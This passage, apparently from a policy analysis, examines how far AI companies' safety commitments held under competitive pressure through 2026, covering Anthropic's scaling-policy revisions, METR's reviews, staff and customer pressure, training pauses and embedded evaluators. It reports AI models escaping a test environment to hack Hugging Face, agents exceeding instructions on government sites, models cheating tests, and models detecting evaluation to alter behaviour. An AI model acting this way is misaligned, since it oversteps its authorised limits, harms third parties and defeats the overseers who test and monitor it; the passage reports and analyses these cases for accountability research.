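Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Some revisions strengthened outside control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can now demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic must also disclose when it has removed something from a public report. But the revisions also narrowed guaranteed staff access to the complete risk reports. Version 3.0 gave them to all staff with regular clearance, whereas version 3.4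 guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly edited copy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that its model is safe, and Anthropic will then match them. If a rival only adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily wait.

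This leaves out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely and most dangerous situation. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's original promise looked like a threshold of 0, since the company would stop even if nobody else did. Under the new promise, in a close race, it would stop only if every serious competitor did. If all the leading companies adopted this rule, each could wait indefinitely for the others. A conditional promise can still be useful, because a company that will match its rivals' restraint gives them a reason to hold back. But this works only if the companies can prove to one another that they are holding back.

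### If a rival goes first

The original promise had an exception. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the American government.

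Other companies' frameworks have similar clauses:

- **OpenAI.** When it revised its framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
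- **Google DeepMind.** Its framework of February 2025 warned that Google's adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".
- **Meta.** Its framework of February 2025 counted a risk only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's own model might not cross the threshold.

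These clauses have some justification, because a company protects few people by restricting a dangerous model when anyone can download a similar one from a competitor. But they can also let the most careless developer set the standard for the rest. Suppose four companies have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a comparable model with safeguards rated 3. A company that promised only to do better than the fifth can drop to 4 and still keep its promise.

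OpenAI's conditions guard against some of this. The duty to announce a change is especially useful, because critics would learn that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and could respond. But OpenAI itself would judge how much the change added to the overall risk, while under pressure to catch up.

### What METR could check

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders something specific to examine. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In October, METR's reviewers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or delete parts of it, but it deleted nothing, and the reviewers changed none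 of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

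METR had much more access for its next assessment, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

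*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days after METR published these findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this judgement on models it expected to build. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it didn't think had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but an outsider can hardly check a judgement about models that don't exist yet.

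Meeting the threshold had limited consequences. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to hold back a model with comparable abilities until it had suitable safeguards, unless it used the policy's escape clause. Version 3.4 requires the company to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and submit its risk reports to an outside expert.

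Anthropic is one of several companies that have given METR access. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a trial assessment early in 2026, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But access may become less informative as models improve. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, a problem that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve.

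### Which promises survived when they became costly?

| Promise | What happened under pressure | Can outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Mostly kept, sometimes late or in thinner form | Yes, usually at once |
| Testing | Kept in outline, with less time or looser rules | Partly |
| Security | Anthropic met ASL-3 after narrowing it; most White House signatories showed little | Hardly |
| Stopping | Anthropic withdrew its promise before it applied; OpenAI and Google made theirs conditional | Only if the company announces it |

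Disclosure requires only a few weeks' work and risks little more than some embarrassment, yet companies in a hurry have delayed it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published a safety report only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Still, Google did publish its report, and xAI eventually published a safety framework.

Testing takes time, and companies in a close race have little to spare. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, which may be true. It is hard to tell whether shorter tests break a promise to test, because companies seldom specify how long the tests should take or what result would block a release.

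A promise with a number in it is harder to reinterpret. In July 2023 OpenAI made an expensive one, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. People could judge whether OpenAI had kept the promise only because former staff talked.

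A company has its own reasons to protect its model weights from theft, so it would provide some security without a promise. A promise matters for the extra security that benefits the public more than the company. Anthropic turned this part of its promise into a recommendation for the industry.

In late November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and writes that Anthropic would stop building AI altogether if it no longer believed it could do so safely. That promise makes no exception for when rivals are careless, but it sets no threshold for stopping, and only Anthropic can say whether it still holds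 that belief.

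## Who can make an AI company pay for a bad reputation?

If Anthropic broke its promise to stop building unsafe AI, nobody would fine it. Any loss (L in the earlier inequality) would come from particular people withdrawing something it needs, such as their work, money or cooperation.

### Staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, which gives those few a lot of power over their employers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within a week. But the staff used their power to support the man the board was trying to restrain, and many of them hoped to sell shares at a price that depended on his return.

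Amodei describes pressure from recruits, who tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but warns that applicants may praise a safety practice just to get the job, because Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture. Rivals will then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice. This preference falsification happens to favour safety, and Mowshowitz thinks its effects are usually good. They may not last, though, if rivals discover that higher salaries attract the same people.

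Anthropic does win the contest for staff. Fortune (2025) covered a report by the investment firm SignalFire which found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, gives newer figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki compares the number of people each company hires with the number who leave. From that ratio we can work out how much a company's net growth would fall if departures doubled and hiring stayed the same:

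| | Hires per departure | Fall in net growth if departures doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | 22 | 5% |
| OpenAI (2025) | 5.7 | 21% |
| Meta (2025) | 3 | 50% |
| Google DeepMind (third quarter of 2026) | About 2 | About 100% |

A wave of resignations would therefore stop DeepMind's growth but barely slow Anthropic's. Losing a tenth of its recruits would hurt Anthropic more than twice as much as a doubling of departures would.

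It is less clear that people change companies because of safety. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race. Zeki's researchers suspected that tighter limits on publishing had also put people off. Of those who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, but 21 per cent went to Meta, which had received a D for safety from the Future of Life Institute in December 2025.

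People who resign can also hurt a company by what they say publicly. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, left in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on slow planning and layers of backup. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. We can't tell whether Robinson's departure prompted any of this. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of one model,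 GPT-6.1 Astra, for failing its safety tests.

Employees who might speak out also have reason to be careful. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. No one has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's exit, but whatever the reason for them, such dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to journalists.

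On 8 October, days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter calling on researchers who had trained with him or on his work to leave too. Bengio (2026) grants that they have real reasons to stay, such as having far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He asks people to join efforts like LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

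The effect of Bengio's advice would depend on who took it. A company slows down if the people who make its models more capable leave, but it may move faster if it loses a safety researcher who might have objected to a shortcut. Some people who leave take jobs where they can monitor their old employer. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Anthropic may lose little work because of his move, but outsiders may become more likely to notice its mistakes.

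Employees can also apply pressure without resigning. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a warning about catastrophe, key staff who were staying endorsed the warning publicly, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A company can more easily dismiss one departing critic as disgruntled than people it still employs.

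### Customers

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military access to Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, which would end its federal contracts and bar the government's other suppliers from working with it. Anthropic publicly refused, and OpenAI replaced it in a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*.

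Customers reacted within a day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often as on the day before. Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, and Claude became the top app in Apple's American store. ChatGPT's daily users fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, but much of this was probably a normal weekend dip, because the number was only 2 per cent lower than on the previous Saturday.

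The anger faded fairly quickly. 9to5Mac reported in March that ChatGPT was back at the top of the store. Year-on-year growth in uninstalls fell from 413 per cent in March to 132 per cent in April, according to figures in Futurism.

We can estimate the lasting effect with the kind of baseline Downs and colleagues suggest. ChatGPT's share of daily American users was already falling by about 2 percentage points a month, from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026. At that rate, it would have reached 39.3 per cent in April. The actual figure was 38.1, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), only about one point below the earlier trend. Claude's share rose from 1.5 to 13.1 per cent over the same three months. It had begun to grow before the dispute, but most of the increase came in March. Customers seem to have rewarded Anthropic much more than they punished OpenAI.

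Even a small boycott could have cost OpenAI as much as its Pentagon contract was worth. OpenAI had 50 million subscribers, and its standard plan cost $20 a month, so it would have lost about that much revenue if 830,000 of them, fewer than 2 per cent, had left for a year. A campaign called QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million signatures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, but signing was free and many of the signatories may never have paid for ChatGPT. Altman later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI kept the contract but made a real concession by amending it to rule out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

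The boycott is weaker evidence that customers would punish reckless development. OpenAI had announced the deal itself, and people who disliked the government or the military could object to it without knowing anything about AI. If a company protects its model weights poorly or lets AI systems do research unchecked, its app works as before, so customers have nothing to react to.

Some customers also punish caution. The Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic's, could threaten it with more than any individual subscriber could. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised Anthropic in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) for holding to its ethics despite "potentially crippling policy responses". Anthropic and OpenAI later pledged to slow AI development, which unsettled some start-ups that buy their models, as Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some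 Startup Customers*. A start-up that has planned its product around next year's model has reason to dislike a delay.

### Investors

Investors could sell their shares in a reckless company or refuse to fund it, but there is little evidence that they do. In January 2026 xAI raised $20 billion while regulators in several countries were condemning its chatbot, Grok, for making sexualised images of real women and of children. Investors do react when a company seems to be falling behind. In one day in February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement showed Google's new chatbot making a factual error about a telescope. The error was harmless, but it suggested that Google was losing to Microsoft and OpenAI.

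Hornstein writes that it was unclear how the pledges to slow down would affect Anthropic's and OpenAI's planned share offerings. The funds that shunned makers of cluster munitions gave up very little profit, but a fund that shunned frontier AI would give up shares in some of the fastest-growing companies in the world, and other investors would gladly buy them.

### Rival researchers and public grades

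In July 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. On 20 August, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 and its overdue safety framework, and it went on to publish cards for several later models. But xAI had also agreed on 31 July to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the legal duties behind the code took effect two days later. The criticism may have led xAI to publish sooner, or xAI may have been preparing for European law anyway.

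xAI's rivals can withhold little from it except their good opinion. A nuclear utility that ignored its peers in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could lose its insurance, but xAI doesn't depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for anything comparable.

The Future of Life Institute tries to make criticism more systematic with its AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, its staff gathered evidence on more than 30 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire for the companies. Independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling superhuman AI, and the institute averaged the grades. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI got a D. Reuters received the reply "Legacy media lies", apparently automatic, when it asked xAI for comment.

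xAI can't dismiss the institute as a commercial competitor, and Elon Musk once gave it $10 million. Yet xAI's grade fell to an F in July 2026, and DeepSeek, which had also got a D in December, failed as well. A failing grade would cost a company much more if insurers, large customers or pension funds refused to deal with anyone who got one.

### Should the work itself be a disgrace?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks this sort of criticism is much too polite. He has argued since 2023 that people should morally stigmatise the AI industry and its workers. They can start shunning it immediately, whereas laws take years to pass. In his view, many researchers would move to other well-paid computing jobs if their friends, relatives and possible partners regarded AI research as shameful, and investors and suppliers would stay away for fear of being tainted. Miller expects AI researchers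 to be especially sensitive to stigma because they are used to admiration. He also thinks disgrace would make laws easier to pass, as it did for chemical weapons. He would welcome back anyone who left the industry and exposed what it was doing.

The boycott of ChatGPT supports Miller's claim about speed, but it faded within weeks. There is little sign so far that shame is keeping people out of the industry. According to Zeki's data, research and engineering hiring across the sector has grown by 23 per cent a year since 2022. Miller could fairly answer that most people haven't tried to stigmatise AI work yet.

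Sceptics point to pornography and gambling, which have made fortunes despite a mild stigma. Miller replies that almost anyone can make pornography with a camera and a small crew, while developing AI takes tens of millions of dollars, cloud computing and several skilled developers. More people could therefore refuse to cooperate with an AI company. This seems right for the leading companies, though such refusals wouldn't stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

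Other critics say it is unproductive to treat people as wicked when there is no shared norm against what they do. Most people see nothing wrong with taking a job at an AI company, so an engineer whom activists call evil will probably stop listening. At least one alignment researcher at OpenAI has reacted this way. But as a general rule, this objection would rule out every campaign for a new norm, including that of the suffragettes, who had to attack laws that most people still accepted.

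The objection is more persuasive as advice about what to condemn. People already think it's wrong to hide a danger from those it threatens. If an executive privately fears a catastrophe but plays it down in public, critics can appeal to that norm without first persuading anyone that AI research is shameful. They can also condemn a practice without condemning everyone involved, which makes it easier for an employee to change sides.

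Stigma might also lead the most careful people to leave first. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers would object to a dangerous shortcut. If stigma drives out half of them and a tenth of the others, the company loses 18 per cent of its researchers but 50 per cent of its likely objectors. Their replacements will tend to be people whom the stigma doesn't bother. Robinson and Benton, who both worked on safety, fit this pattern, although two cases are weak evidence. Miller would accept the loss, because he thinks safety staff mainly make the companies look respectable. If he is wrong, a moderate stigma could be worse than none, since it would remove the objectors without stopping the work. To achieve what he wants, stigma would have to drive away most of the other researchers too.

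### Companies with little to lose

A company is most exposed to this pressure if its employees and customers care about safety. DeepSeek is much less exposed. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and gives away its model weights, so foreign customers can't hurt it much by cancelling subscriptions, and anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it. Musk controls xAI and has promoted Grok as less restrained than its competitors, so criticism from safety researchers may even help advertise it.

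Suppose a shortcut would earn an AI company $100 million, and exposure would cost it only $50 million in lost staff and customers. Better monitoring couldn't deter the company, because it would gain $50 million even if exposure were certain.

A bad reputation can also hurt a company less over time. When the company ignores criticism, some of its employees and customers leave in response, and those who remain are less likely to object to the next shortcut.

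## Did public pressure slow AI development in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had much to lose from a bad reputation, slowed down parts of their work in 2026. Their staff and much of the public wanted them to, but their models had also begun breaking into other people's computers, and an election was coming. Any one of these might have been enough.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

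In early June, Anthropic wrote that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development if necessary, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should make the rules. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Redwood Research, an outside group that investigated, concluded that the models were trying to get a high score and had no long-term plan, as Nolan (2026) reports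 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic disclosed three less severe incidents of its own the same month.

According to Nolan, these incidents prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by 1,171 employees. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours. Endorsing it required little of them, because the signatories only asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for this without waiting for the government.

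In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, though he considered current models low-risk.

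On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction, although the details needed work.

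In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He didn't propose stopping training, and he expected progress to keep seeming fast.

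Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. He said the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thought current models were far more informative, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". Under its text, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

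1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
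4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but none of their commitments required them to slow down. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. OpenAI launched products the same day that make AI more persistent and independent.

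### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

Companies build a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted one stage or the other at least four times:

| | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
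| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | From 25 September; resumption reported on 24 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then. The company wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

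OpenAI had also promised earlier, in its frontier safety framework, to hold back development of any model that was dangerously good at hacking until it had suitable safeguards. It had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra was that capable, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would hold back its development. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The framework therefore seems to have restrained OpenAI somewhat, though not for long. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the framework's threshold and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

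Anthropic's summer pause became public the same day. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability, and that most of its reinforcement learning had since resumed. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some product teams had stopped developing new features. Nolan writes that the company began moving the engineers in April, months before the staff statement.

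OpenAI announced its September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition that nobody outside the company could check.

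Anthropic's delay in November was the longest, and no accident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day rule on using new models to build others, though only an insider could tell whether it follows the rule.

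A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one generation of models and be using the time and computing power for reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. An internal schedule from before the decision would settle the question if it showed a November start. Another reader thought a fake pause was unlikely for now, because Anthropic would lose trust for a very minor gain, but possible in the last few months before superintelligence. The repeated game described earlier gives the same result, since trust is worth less to a company that expects the race to end soon.

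Even if all these pauses were real, six weeks is far short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

### Record scores in November

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, beating the previous record of 169. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, found that the new score was above the index's earlier trend, and reported on 17 November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

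Pauses this short would barely show in the scores, so the scores are weak evidence that nobody slowed down. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, stopping all progress for two weeks would reduce the gain by about half a point, and stopping for six weeks would reduce it by about 1.6 points. The two latest records were five points apart, which is more than four months' progress at the old rate.

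After pretraining, a model still needs reinforcement learning and safety tests, which can take months, so much of the work behind the November models came before the endorsements of 12 September. The summer pauses affected reinforcement learning, so they could have delayed these models a little. But Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model that won't begin pretraining until January, so any effect on releases will appear only in 2027.

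Projecting the old trend forward, as Downs and colleagues suggest for treaties, doesn't work well here. If AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei says, the companies could have held back and still progressed faster than the old trend. The November scores suggest that whatever was driving progress had a larger effect than the pauses.

### Was it a norm cascade?

The four leaders who spoke on 12 September had all seen the same incidents and faced the same public alarm, so they may well have been reacting to those rather than to each other. Amodei spoke first, followed by Musk, Altman and Hassabis. That order also fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have done so.

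Musk, Altman and Hassabis were partly imitating Amodei, since they all mentioned him by name. The speed of the responses also suggests that some of them had held this opinion for a while. Hassabis and Amodei had both said in January that they would support a pause if everyone joined, so the essay may have shown executives how many of their rivals were waiting for the same thing.

There is little sign, though, that companies suffered more for staying out as others joined, as they would in a norm cascade. By early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed pausing any training. It isn't clear that Google, Meta or xAI lost staff or customers by carrying on. A company gives up nothing by endorsing an essay, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what it would do if slowing down meant losing the lead.

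In August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been holding back some of its riskier training since the July incidents. Anthropic is unlikely to have paused to win praise, because it had kept the pause quiet. OpenAI's announcement probably gave it a reason to disclose the pause by making pausing something to be proud of. Nolan writes that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look the most attuned to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left.

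So the norm spread quickly in what companies said about themselves, but more slowly in what they did.

### Other reasons to slow down

The incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training after their models misbehaved, and they used the time to tighten security and monitoring. They would have had practical reasons to do so even if the incidents had never become public. A company can't rely on its test results if its models cheat, and it may be liable for the damage if they break into someone else's systems. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible success for the staff statement, but hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

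Fear of new laws is a more plausible explanation for the endorsements than for the pauses. Berkowitz reports that 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. The companies may have seen announcing a slowdown as the only way to avoid a much harsher one. But OpenAI's summer pause came weeks before this push in Congress, and President Trump was not threatening the companies. He told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

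Sacks suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of playing politics. On the night of 12 September he dared them to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. OpenAI paused again that month, but only after more trouble with its agents. Anthropic's six-week delay answers Sacks better, because Amodei announced it after the election and no incident had forced it. Still, another of StanislavKrym's readers noticed that the delay would end about when the new Congress took its seats.

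Planned share offerings could have pushed the companies to speed up or slow down, since investors want fast growth but dislike scandals. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Waiting may not have been a large sacrifice, since OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, according to press reports that Basu cites. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, and its draft prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning gave Anthropic good reason to show investors that it was doing something about the danger.

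Google, Meta and xAI had technical delays in 2026, so a late model from one of them is no evidence of restraint.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have paused some training in the summer even without public pressure. The pressure seems to have mattered more afterwards, when it gave them reasons to disclose their pauses and promise outsiders more access. Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for a slowdown that public pressure helped cause, but the evidence for its size and motive is Amodei's own account.

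Some critics thought the steps were inadequate even if the companies were sincere. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan the summer pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The forecaster Eli Lifland has also argued that the steps fall short.

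### What could an embedded evaluator see?

Amodei would address the problem of verification by admitting embedded evaluators. ABC News describes teams with their own offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks.

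On 12 September, Anthropic committed to working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. Altman called the idea great and said that OpenAI would follow. The White House accord is weaker on this point, because a company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor who visits occasionally.

An evaluator with access to schedules and computing records could check whether Anthropic really planned to start pretraining in November, whether it left its computers idle or used them for something else, and whether it is keeping its 14-day rule. Outsiders can't check these things. The evaluator could publish the answers without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from an assessment in October because it might have helped other developers, but rivals need little more than a yes or no to know whether a pause is real.

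In the repeated game, when the race might end after any round, restraint survived only if rivals saw at least about 39 per cent of defections. Evaluators could therefore make restraint the better choice by raising that share from a quarter to a half, provided that rivals also admitted evaluators and all the evaluators could report what they found.

Bank supervisors are backed by law, whereas a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. Their removal would at least be public, as conspicuous as a missing safety report, and rivals could treat it as a warning. It would be harder to notice if a company kept its evaluators but steered them away from the most sensitive work. A small team also can't watch everything, especially if AI systems are doing much of the research faster than people can follow.

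### A limit on capability

Evaluators can verify a limit only if the companies agree on one. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that companies might need to slow down as AI took over more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In November Amodei proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

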